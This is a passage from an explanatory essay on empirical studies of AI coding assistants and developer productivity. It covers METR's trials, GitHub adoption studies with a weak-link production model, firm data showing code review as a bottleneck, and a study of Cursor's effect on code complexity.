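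This is why METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. But that argument assumes that developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, and the first trial is a strong reason to doubt that they know which those are. Most of its participants kept using Cursor although it had slowed the group down, so reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that AI is faster.

The second trial offers a partial check, because developers again gave forecasts before the coin toss. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Their forecasts therefore seem somewhat informative, though the savings were far below 50%. If AI saved 12% on Ana's three withheld tasks instead, her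 average saving would be 6.4%.

TFD also estimated effects for individual developers, the largest of which was a 25% reduction. To allow roughly for selection, TFD then assumed that half the relevant work was missing and that the missing work resembled the most favourable results in the sample, which gave a 20% reduction overall. This estimate is deliberately high. TFD also tried several ways of splitting the tasks, picked a threshold that made the difference larger, and gave no confidence intervals. The true effect may lie outside this range because the data don't include the tasks that developers most wanted to do with AI.

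In February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding these developers up more than it had a year earlier, though the trial could not establish by how much. That seems right. The agents available in late 2026 are much better still, so the 19% slowdown is a poor forecast of how anyone would do with them.

### METR's estimates since then

METR's *Notes* up to mid-November 2026 contain no new trial of developers working with and without AI. METR has instead published larger numbers from weaker methods.

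In February 2026, METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer unaided, and dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13. Amy Deng, who did the analysis, calls this a soft upper bound, partly because the model usually estimated longer times than people did. The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. This suggests that timing tasks one at a time may miss some of the benefit, although the extra work done in parallel may be worth less.

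That last problem affects every estimate of this kind. METR (2026) illustrates it with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, and she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, her old workload would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under simple assumptions, the increase in the value of her work lies between the two. The gap widens when AI makes some tasks very quick, because people then do things they would never have bothered with before.

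METR (2026) found the same distinction in people's own estimates when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they do cast some doubt on the estimates. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

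Kwa instead starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, total output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model. Adjusting for wordier code, at the rate found in the first trial, lowers the estimate to roughly 2. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with, and it depends heavily on the extra code being useful.

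The fixed-task pilot described earlier uses one of the replacement designs METR had proposed, which prevents people from withholding tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast the company's models improve. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises that rate as roughly twice the previous pace. Neither of these newer pieces of METR-related work compares developers working with and without AI.

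### Knowing when the tool helps

Developers need to learn to decide, task by task, whether to use an assistant and when to give up on it. One developer in the first trial spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before undoing everything and writing the change by hand. Experience alone doesn't seem to teach this judgement, since these developers had worked on their projects for years and still misjudged AI's effect on their speed after weeks of use. They could, however, estimate how long a task would take, and a student can build on that. She can write down a forecast before starting, flip a coin to decide whether to use AI on tasks she would happily do either way, and record her working time until the change has passed review. She should also note how well she knows the code, because familiarity seems to make a difference. She'll need dozens of tasks for a meaningful comparison,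 and should repeat it when the tools change. METR hasn't tested whether keeping such records improves judgement, but they would give her better evidence than how fast the work felt.

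## From code written to software released: 100,000 GitHub developers

METR stopped timing each task once the change had passed review, and the Copilot trials counted pull requests, so neither shows whether users ended up with more software. Demirer and colleagues track the work from lines of code through to releases and app downloads, for more than 100,000 GitHub developers who started using a coding assistant between 2022 and 2025. The gains shrink along the way, with all three generations of assistant together associated with about 180% more commits a week but only about 30% more releases.

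Developers were not randomly assigned to use the assistants, so the accuracy of these figures depends on how well the researchers identified adopters and estimated what they would have done without the assistants.

### Finding the adopters

GitHub's public records show who committed what and when, but usually not whether an assistant helped, so the researchers looked for other evidence. Microsoft gave them the dates of Copilot subscriptions from 2022, when a subscription included only autocomplete, and the date on which each user first tried Copilot's synchronous agent. Claude Code reads project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so the researchers used a developer's first commit to such a file as the adoption date. Asynchronous agents are easier to spot because they open pull requests themselves. Copilot's agent does this from its own bot account, and Codex uses branches whose names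 begin with "codex/". By 22 December 2025 the researchers had collected about 694,000 public pull requests from Copilot's agent and 2.6 million from Codex.

People who adopt an asynchronous agent usually use a synchronous one too. For these developers, the researchers therefore used commits inside an agent's pull requests to measure the asynchronous effect and all other commits to measure the synchronous effect.

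For comparison, they drew on 5.5 million long-standing GitHub accounts, leaving out anyone who had visibly adopted one of the tools. Suppose Ana first commits a CLAUDE.md file on 10 June 2025. Her match, Ben, is a similarly active developer who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. Before the matching date Ana averaged 4 commits a week and Ben 5. Six months later she makes 10 a week, and he had made 6. Each developer's output is divided by its own earlier average:

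effect = 10/4 − 6/5 = 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, or 130%

The main results average such differences over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment heavily at first and then calm down.

This method gives every developer equal weight, however little they do. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their gains are 100% and 10%. The average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The typical adopter of an agent made two or three public commits a week beforehand, which is much closer to the first developer.

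### Gains at each layer

| Layer | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

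The headline figures in the last column are running totals. For commits, the total rises from roughly 40% with autocomplete to 140% with synchronous agents and 180% with asynchronous ones. Demirer and colleagues add up estimates from different people in different years, and no one in the data was observed going from no AI to all three tools. The 30% for releases also excludes asynchronous agents, which cannot publish a release, so comparing it with 180% slightly exaggerates the drop. The figures for synchronous agents alone make a cleaner comparison: 741% more lines, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

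In the bottom two rows, a "project" is any repository the developer committed to in a given week, so 50% more projects means that people worked on more repositories, not that they finished more. The release measure counts how many of the repositories a developer committed to over the last twelve weeks published a release this week. A colleague's release counts, and two releases of one project in the same week count once. Developers who work on more repositories will therefore tend to score higher, even if no single project releases more often. Users of synchronous agents worked on 26% more repositories, which may account for nearly all of the 20% rise in releases. However, the two figures come from different groups, because the release analysis includes only the roughly 12% of agent adopters with a recent release.

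Results varied widely between tools. Adopters of Claude Code had 29% more releases, while the increase for Codex and Copilot's synchronous agent was close to zero. Claude Code users may have been more skilled to begin with. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models explain the growing gains more than experience with the tool does. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits was fairly steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early adopters of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change in that period, showed no such rise. Models have improved a lot since then, so the effect sizes in the table are already out of date.

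The gains also depend heavily on how active developers were before. For the most active tenth, synchronous agents raised commits by 12% and pull requests by 9%, but had no detectable effect on releases. Many of the very large percentage gains come from people who had committed almost no public code. For an employer whose staff write code all day, the 12% is probably more relevant than the 109%, although some full-time professionals work mostly on private code and look inactive in these records.

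### Docker, or what happens without AI

Adopters and their matches followed the same trend on every measure before adoption, which is a good answer to the worry that developers adopt tools just as they get busy. The results also agree with those of the randomised Copilot trials, but this is less reassuring because the trials' interval was so wide.

They also ran the whole analysis on two products without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro is a paid account with extra features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and leaves a file in the repository much as Claude Code does.

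| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Pro (no AI) | +179% | +14% | −23% | +8% |
| Docker (no AI) | +183% | +23% | +22% | +12% |
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Synchronous agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues describe the effects of the non-AI tools as much smaller at every layer. That is true compared with agents when it comes to writing code, but not for releases, where Docker had a slightly larger effect than autocomplete and more than half the effect of agents. The 8-point difference between agents and Docker could easily be due to chance. Autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code also looks much less impressive next to the 183% increase for a tool that doesn't write any code. Most of the GitHub Pro figures could also be due to chance, because only about 1,200 people in the sample adopted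 it.

Subtracting the Docker column from everything would be too harsh, since Docker may really help people ship software. In numbers of commits rather than percentages, neither product had a detectable effect, while Claude Code added about four commits a week. Merged pull requests across all public GitHub projects rose above their old trend in early 2025, and by early 2026 more than 5% of public commits carried Claude Code's signature. Agents clearly led people to write more code. The evidence that they led to more releases is much weaker, and the true gain in releases could be anything from almost nothing to a bit over 20%.

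### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues counted the new apps on four marketplaces each month to see whether people got more software they wanted. They excluded apps from large companies such as Google and Apple.

New apps on Apple's App Store numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play fell from over 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no change.

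The researchers then totaled the use each month's new apps got in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two large stores. The total didn't rise on any of the three stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

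Newer counts from Apple's store look similar. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that the number of new apps a year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, and that the first quarter of 2026 had 84% more new apps than the same quarter of 2025. In *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, Mendes (2026) reports that new apps doubled in the first half of the year while downloads rose by 2%.

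The surge in new apps is evidence about the market, and only loosely about developers' productivity. TechSpot (2026) attributes it mainly to people with little or no coding experience, who describe an app to tools like Replit or Bolt.new and publish the result. Demirer and colleagues left those tools out of their developer analysis. A doubling of new apps could therefore come entirely from new authors, even if no professional developer released more than before.

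It is also unclear why the new apps go unused. They may be bad, but even an excellent app can go unnoticed when people have limited time for their phones and twice as many apps compete for the same search results. The researchers say their data can't separate these explanations. Three months is also a short time to find an audience.

### The production model

A huge increase in code led to only a small increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by arguing that each of the six layers, from lines of code to releases, needs effort as well as input from the layer below. Somebody has to decide which edits belong together, check that they work, and fit them in with everyone else's changes. If the layer below delivers more but the effort stays the same, only part of the gain reaches the next layer. Economists call this the weak-link idea and usually apply it to whole economies.

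An assistant can help at a layer by making a person's own effort more productive, as autocomplete does for typing, or by producing the output itself, which a person then has to review. In the model, synchronous agents produce lines and files and help people with commits and pull requests, asynchronous agents produce everything up to the pull request, and neither kind helps at the last two layers.

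The formula for how much of a gain passes from one layer to the next is

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- A is the factor by which output grows in the layer below. If pull requests double, A = 2.
- G is the resulting growth factor in the layer above. G = 1.2 means 20% more.
- θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures how heavily the upper layer depends on the lower one. For a small change, 1% more input from below gives θ% more output.
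- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra input from below can replace effort in the upper layer. Near 0, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra ones of one kind are useless. Above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.
- ρ (rho) is σ rewritten in a form that makes the formula shorter.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25, so ρ = (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Take θ = 0.5 as an illustration and let the layer below double its output:

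G = [0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

When the layer below doubles its output, output in the layer above rises 21%. If the layer below produces ten times as much, the first term in the brackets shrinks almost to zero, and G reaches only 1.26. As A grows without limit, that term disappears and G approaches its maximum of 0.5^(−1/3), which also rounds to 1.26.

The ceiling depends on σ being below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula turns into G = A^θ, which never levels off:

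| Growth in the layer below | Growth above if σ = 0.25 | Growth above if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.26 | 3.16 |
| 100 times | 1.26 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | Unlimited |

In this model, the dispute over whether easily produced code will transform software output is about σ, which measures how well more code can substitute for human checking and judgement. The gains continue if code can replace them even moderately well, and otherwise they soon stop.

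### Where the 0.25 comes from

The researchers estimated σ and θ from autocomplete alone, because it enters the chain at just one point. They took its 228% gain in lines as the starting shock, applied the formula five times in a row, and looked for the values that best reproduced the gains further up. These were σ ≈ 0.25 and θ ≈ 0.75. The fit is good:

| Layer | Gain according to the model | Measured gain |
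|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With these values, the stage of development a tool helps with matters more than how powerful the tool is. Even an unlimited supply of code that took no effort to write would raise releases by only about 9%, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gains possible from faster typing. A tool that did not speed up typing but let people handle 15% more projects would raise releases by 10%.

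If synchronous agents only wrote lines of code, the model's formula would give 32% more commits and 20% more pull requests, but the measured gains were 109% and 65%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the excess to agents also helping directly with the later layers. This is plausible, since agents edit whole files and prepare changes for review. It also makes the model hard to refute, because any surprisingly large gain can be counted as help at a later layer.

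A fairer test starts from pull requests, the last layer where agents are supposed to help. From a 65% gain there, the formula gives 34% more projects and 21% more releases, fairly close to the measured gains of 26% and 20%.

Docker's results raise a bigger concern. Its gains also shrink from 183% for lines to 12% for releases, though nobody thinks Docker floods reviewers with machine-written code. Line counts may simply rise sharply whenever a developer gets busy. If that explains much of autocomplete's 228% gain, the initial productivity shock was far smaller, a larger share of it reached releases, and the estimate of σ is too low. The researchers call their model highly stylised and their estimate suggestive. The 0.25 is better read as a sign that σ is probably below 1 than as a measured constant.

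### Other ways the argument could fail

In Demirer and colleagues' theory, the final output is the quality of the released software, but their data only record whether a release happened. If a team that releases monthly kept that schedule but doubled the improvements in each version, the data would show no gain. Alternatively, AI-written code may be worse, and the later steps may be slow because people are fixing it. The remedy would then be better models, and hiring more reviewers would not solve the underlying problem.

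The formula also assumes that human effort at each later step is fixed. But when an agent saves Ana three hours, she can spend them reviewing a colleague's work. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their repositories, with 228 developers elsewhere as a control group. The adopters' coding effort stayed about the same, but they did somewhat more testing, and their pull request descriptions were 77% longer. Effort seems to be shifting to later steps, although the agents may well have written the longer descriptions. If people are already shifting their time, the measured gains include the benefit, and the limit with fixed effort is even tighter than the estimate. Over a few years, though, companies can also hire and reorganise, which would loosen the limit.

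All the activity comes from public repositories. In November 2025, only 24% of the people who used Copilot's asynchronous agent appeared in the public data, and the rest used it on private code. Those who appeared did 73% of their agent work in public. The researchers find this reassuring, but the figure doesn't cover the other three quarters, many of whom presumably work in companies with compulsory reviews, security checks and managers who decide what ships. Some evidence from such companies comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), who find in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that review times rise after firms adopt agents.

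Some of the gap may also be a delay. Releases rose gradually after adoption, while commits jumped, and the analysis follows each developer for at most 30 weeks. A project that adopted an agent in autumn 2025 may have shipped its big new version after the data ended in March 2026. Delay can't explain the whole gap, because small projects release often, but the 20% gain in releases could well grow.

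### Loosening the limit

In the model, getting more releases depends on changing the later steps rather than writing more code. Agents could write code that needs less checking, or they could take over reviewing and integrating, which has already begun with agents that open their own pull requests. But each step that AI takes over only moves the limit to the next one. The ceiling disappears when AI can do every remaining step without a person, or when extra output from earlier steps substitutes for human effort well enough that σ reaches 1.

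Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggests that employers could also use smaller teams, which spend less time coordinating, and move staff to merging, releasing and maintaining software. Companies could either retrain their developers for those jobs or keep them where they are and run more teams on more projects. Demirer also expects AI to help with slow approvals and other steps that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. These ideas follow sensibly from the model, but the study didn't test them.

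On this account, human work becomes scarce at any step that still needs a person and gets more input than that person can handle. With the agents of 2025, those steps were checking machine-written changes, deciding whether they belonged in the project, and judging when the software was good enough to release. The unused apps suggest adding another step, finding out what people want. The model treats an hour of effort as the same whoever supplies it, so we can't use it to tell whether a new graduate could do these jobs or how much coding experience she would need first. But the scarce step has moved since 2022 and will move again, so there is reason not to train her for one step alone. A student who has taken a few small projects from an issue to a release with real users will at least have encountered every step that might become scarce next.

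## Code review as the bottleneck: 718 companies

Public GitHub records show little of what happens inside companies, where a colleague usually has to approve each change. Demirer and colleagues inferred that human work at the later steps holds back releases, but they couldn't observe that work. Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, were able to observe it using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells managers an overview of their software teams' work. Jellyfish combines staff records, coding activity, calendars, use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and tasks from issue trackers such as Jira. The August 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's paper covers about 300 million recorded events from 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

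### Comparing early and late adopters

Chen and Stratton use a staggered version of difference-in-differences, in which firms that adopt a tool later serve as the comparison for firms that adopt it earlier. If firm A gives its developers an agent in June 2025 and firm B waits until December, the study uses B's results until then to estimate what A would have done without one. Once B has an agent too, the comparison has to rely on firms that still don't.

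As before, the method assumes that both firms would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing to how companies buy software. Someone has to gather information, get the tool past the security and legal departments and often run a pilot. The time this takes varies a lot between firms, for reasons that probably have little to do with their growth. The argument is decent, because a legal department is unlikely to time its approval to the start of a big project, as an individual developer could when adopting a tool.

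Lasting differences between firms do not bias the estimate either, because the method compares changes rather than levels. A company that has always been cautious can adopt late and review strictly without distorting the result. But other changes made at the same time as adoption can bias it. If a new head of engineering buys Claude Code licences and tightens the review rules in the same quarter, the estimated effect of the agent will include the effect of the stricter rules.

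Chen and Stratton also count a whole firm as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use the tool, which dilutes the effect much as unused offers did in the Copilot trials. They think this is probably why their estimates are lower than most others.

### More code, few extra finished tasks

The paper estimates the effects of agents separately from those of earlier tools:

| Outcome | Autocomplete and chat tools | Agents |
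|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Jira issues resolved | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| Jira epics resolved | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

A Jira issue is a single task, which counts as resolved once its code is live. An epic is a whole project or feature. The estimates for agents rule out a rise in output of more than 12%, but a useful gain is still possible. Pull requests rose by 23%, so at most about half of that increase reached users as finished tasks. Applying the weak-link formula of Demirer and colleagues to a 23% rise in pull requests gives about 11% more releases, so the two studies are compatible even though one counts releases and the other counts issues.

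Counting issues would miss a gain in output if each issue had begun to cover more work. Chen and Stratton checked for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. The check would still miss work that has no issue. A developer who asks an agent to fix a small annoyance may never open one, in which case the fix counts as code but not as output.

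The results have already moved. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a version of the paper from 14 November:

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Jira issues resolved | Rise above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |

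The new estimate for issues is higher than the 12% limit in the August version. The two are compatible because the limit applied only to the agents that firms were using up to March 2026, and better ones were available five months later. The set of firms also changed, so better agents may not explain the whole difference. Issues still rose only a bit more than a third as fast as pull requests.

### What happens in review

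Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopt agents, reviews take longer, and reviewers ask for revisions more often and write more comments. The August version's figures come second-hand from an AI-generated article, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). According to the article, average review time rose 49%, comments per pull request rose 35%, and the share of pull requests with changes requested rose from 13% to 25%. Woodruff gives similar figures for November, with 56% more time from submission to approval and 39% more comments. It is therefore safer to say that review time rose by about half than by exactly 49%.

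Because requests for revision nearly double, reviewers' work grows faster than the number of pull requests. Suppose a company's developers submit 100 pull requests a week before they get agents, and reviewers send back 13. With agents, developers submit 123 and reviewers send back 31. Submissions rise 23%, but the number accepted at the first attempt rises only 6%, from 87 to 92. If each rejected pull request needs one more review, reviewers go from 113 reviews a week to 154, a rise of 36%. Developers lose time too. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites a figure that developers at Google spend about an hour actively steering each change from submission to merge.

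Waiting explains much of the delay. In the November version, pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then took 59% longer. Some of that extra review time was presumably spent waiting for pull request authors to reply. If 36% more pull requests each needed 59% more of a reviewer's attention, total reviewing effort would more than double. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on reviewing rose by only 43%, while labour spent on coding fell by 23%.

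### Worse code, or stricter reviewers?

Lower code quality is the obvious explanation for the extra revisions. Pull requests did not get significantly bigger, so reviewers weren't just reading more lines at a time, and Pipeline Mag concludes that agents submit less finished drafts than people do. Chen and Stratton's theoretical model also allows for AI lowering the quality of code while raising its quantity.

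But reviewers may have become stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated commits caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve AI-written code. Only one person on the project could approve it, and they looked at the junior's work about once a week. A rule like that lengthens reviews even when the code is fine. Reviewers may also look harder for faults when they know an agent wrote the code.

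The November version finds no significant change in bug reports per developer. This could mean that agents wrote worse code and reviewers caught the extra faults, or that the code was no worse and reviewers were just stricter. Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it without reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. Woodruff also notes that the paper has no data on outages, which matter more than the number of bug reports.

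The 35% rise in review comments is weaker evidence of careful human review than it looks, because AI tools may have written most of the added text. Nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, and those tools wrote 23% of review comments, although they appeared on only 11% of pull requests. If an average pull request used to get 100 words of comment and now gets 135, and AI tools wrote 23% of the new total, people wrote about 104 words, hardly more than before. This calculation assumes that the 35% rise includes comments by AI tools and that those comments are as long as people's.

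*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* quotes figures that show a different pattern, from Faros AI, another company that analyses software teams' activity. They cover more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%, the average pull request grew by 154% and bugs rose by 9%. Longer reviews are unsurprising when pull requests grow that much. Teams that choose to use AI heavily probably differ from other teams in many ways, so Chen and Stratton's comparison over time is a better guide to the tools' effects.

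Hiring more reviewers only partly solves the problem, because a company can't quickly hire people who already know its code. In the November data, people who knew the code did 83% of the reviews, compared with 17% if firms had picked reviewers at random. In Chen and Stratton's simulation up to 2031, software output rises 58% and then levels off if reviewing continues at its current speed, but rises 341% if reviewing speeds up as much as coding does. Five-year projections like these are very uncertain, though the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the speed of review.

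### Did firms cut staff?

Agents had no detectable effect on employment. Chen and Stratton count total staff as the people who list the firm as their employer on LinkedIn, and engineers as those active on Jellyfish. They rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

The second limit is very loose. A firm with 200 engineers could have lost 27 of them and stayed within it. The tight limit on total staff doesn't help much, because engineers are often a small part of a company. If they make up a tenth of the staff, a 13.8% cut in engineers lowers the total by only 1.4%, well within that limit. If nobody else's job changes, the limit on total staff is a tighter check on engineering losses than the direct measure only where engineers are over about a fifth of the workforce. The results are therefore evidence against mass layoffs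 across whole companies, but they don't rule out a substantial fall in engineering jobs.

Another problem is that companies had had usable agents for only about a year when the data ended. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI of any kind in 2023. Relative to non-adopters, their employment was 6% below its previous path after two years and 11% below it by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less rather than laying people off. An 11% fall among engineers would be well within Chen and Stratton's limit.

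Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, also describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. Interviews with Anthropic's own customers are weak evidence about the whole economy, but the pattern matches the Danish one. Reduced hiring would matter most to people applying for their first job, and neither of Chen and Stratton's headcounts shows who the firms stopped hiring.

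### Faster reviews in open source

Awan's study of 669 open-source developers found longer pull request descriptions and somewhat more testing after agents arrived. The developers' code reviews also became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Taken alone, the change in reviews would support the theory of automation complacency, which holds that people check a machine's work less carefully once they get used to relying on it.

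However, the 228 developers in repositories without agents changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the drift to wider changes in software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) uses the same collection of agents' pull requests but has no control group. It finds rising approval and declining scrutiny across 11,429 reviews by 400 reviewers. The results don't show whether the reviewers grew careless or the agents, all of which received updates in 2025, had earned more trust.

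Awan's control group may include AI users, since contributors to a repository without visible agent activity can still run Claude Code on their own machines and submit the result under their own names. Comparing the two groups would then hide part of AI's effect on reviewing. The study is also small next to Chen and Stratton's, with developers from 103 repositories, so it could easily miss a modest change.

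Even if both results are accepted as reported, they conflict less than they seem to. Chen and Stratton's figures are also relative to firms that hadn't yet adopted agents, so reviews could be getting faster everywhere, but by less at the firms that had. The question is why agents slowed reviews in companies but made no detectable difference in open source.

Companies' obligation to review code is probably a large part of the explanation. Their customers suffer when a bad change goes live, and managers can respond to an outage by requiring senior approval for later changes. Managers can also move paid staff from coding to reviewing, as these firms seem to have done. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, who can skim pull requests or leave them unanswered when they don't have time to review them all. Pull requests that nobody reviews may never show up in a measure of review time.

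The samples differ too. Firms that pay for a service like Jellyfish presumably care more than most about how their teams work, and they may have stricter review rules. A small company without such rules could look more like the open-source projects, but neither study covers such companies well.

### Learning to review

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls review the most leveraged skill in software right now, and the queues inside these companies give that view some support. None of these studies tested whether training makes people better at it. Most reviewers already know the code and rely on that knowledge, so a student would probably learn more by working in one repository for a term and then reviewing changes to it than by judging fragments of strangers' projects. The changes could include agent-written ones in which the teacher has planted faults, and the teacher can count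 the faults the student finds and the sound code she wrongly objects to. Agents also give developers more to supervise, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) lists understanding changes across many files, deciding when to interrupt and answering an agent's requests for permission. The easiest habit to teach is probably reviewing an agent's draft properly before asking a colleague to review it. Each pull request that passes first time saves a senior engineer a second review.

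## Speed and code quality after adopting Cursor: 806 open-source projects

A reviewer judges one change at a time, and a function that is slightly harder to read than necessary will usually pass. Fifty such functions slow down everyone who works on the program. Technical debt is developers' term for shortcuts in code that make later changes slower or riskier. Timing a task or counting pull requests misses these effects because they show up in later work.

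*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines development speed and code quality in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor. In the month of adoption, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as the researchers estimate they would have without Cursor. That increase was gone after two months, but the code remained more complex and continued to produce more warnings.

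### Dating adoption from a settings file

Cursor lets a team store instructions for the assistant in the repository, in a file called .cursorrules or a folder called .cursor. He and colleagues searched GitHub for these and used the date of the first commit that touched one as the adoption date. Demirer and colleagues dated Claude Code adoption in much the same way, but followed individual developers rather than whole projects. He and colleagues found 3,306 repositories and dropped those with fewer than 10 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), which removed most coursework and toy programs. Most of the remaining 806 adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

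To build a comparison group, the researchers estimated how likely each project in a large pool of others was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and recent activity. They matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters with a similar likelihood and the same main programming language, which gave 1,380 comparison projects. The final models use 801 adopters and 1,172 matches. Adopters averaged 1,076 pull requests before adoption and their matches 266, so the matching is far from perfect, though difference-in-differences allows for lasting gaps like this one.

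A settings file shows that somebody on the project tried Cursor, but not how many people used it or for how long. Some of the comparison projects surely used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the estimates describe the effect of adopting Cursor on top of whatever tools developers already had.

He and colleagues measured speed each month by commits and lines added. For quality they used SonarQube, a program that analyzes code without running it. It reports static-analysis warnings, for example about an unused variable or a password written into the code, and the share of duplicated lines. It also gives a complexity score, which rises with every branch a reader has to follow, and by more when one branch is inside another.

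### Two fast months

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |

Commits rose 55% in the first month after adoption and 14.5% in the second. After that, neither commits nor lines differed clearly from what the researchers would have expected without Cursor.

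The typical project had three contributors and 209 commits in total. In a project that small, one person working over a weekend can triple the month's line count. Projects may also have adopted Cursor just as they started a large piece of work, although adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption. The pattern was weaker but still held when the researchers kept only months with at least ten commits, so it doesn't come just from small projects going quiet.

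Developers may have stopped using Cursor. Projects did keep adding more code in months when an edit to the Cursor settings suggested the team was still using it. He et al. suspect that many open-source developers got excited, then frustrated, and then gave up. That's plausible, but people edit settings in months when they are working on the project, so the comparison is biased in Cursor's favor.

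### How much does complexity slow a project?

He and colleagues also tried to measure whether accumulated complexity slows later work. This is hard because the influence runs both ways: a busy month produces complicated code, and complicated code may make the next month less productive. Their solution was to predict each project's current complexity from its complexity two and three months earlier, and to relate only the predicted part to the next month's output. This is the instrumental-variables method again, with old complexity in place of the Copilot lottery. It is less trustworthy here, because nobody assigned the old complexity by chance. Leaving out the terms for project size, past output and so on, the result is

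log(lines added next month) = 1.044 × Cursor − 0.718 × log(complexity)

where Cursor is 1 for adopters and 0 for everyone else. At unchanged complexity, Cursor multiplies output by e^1.044, or about 2.84. If complexity grows by a factor k, output is multiplied by k^(−0.718), so doubling the complexity costs 39% of the lines.

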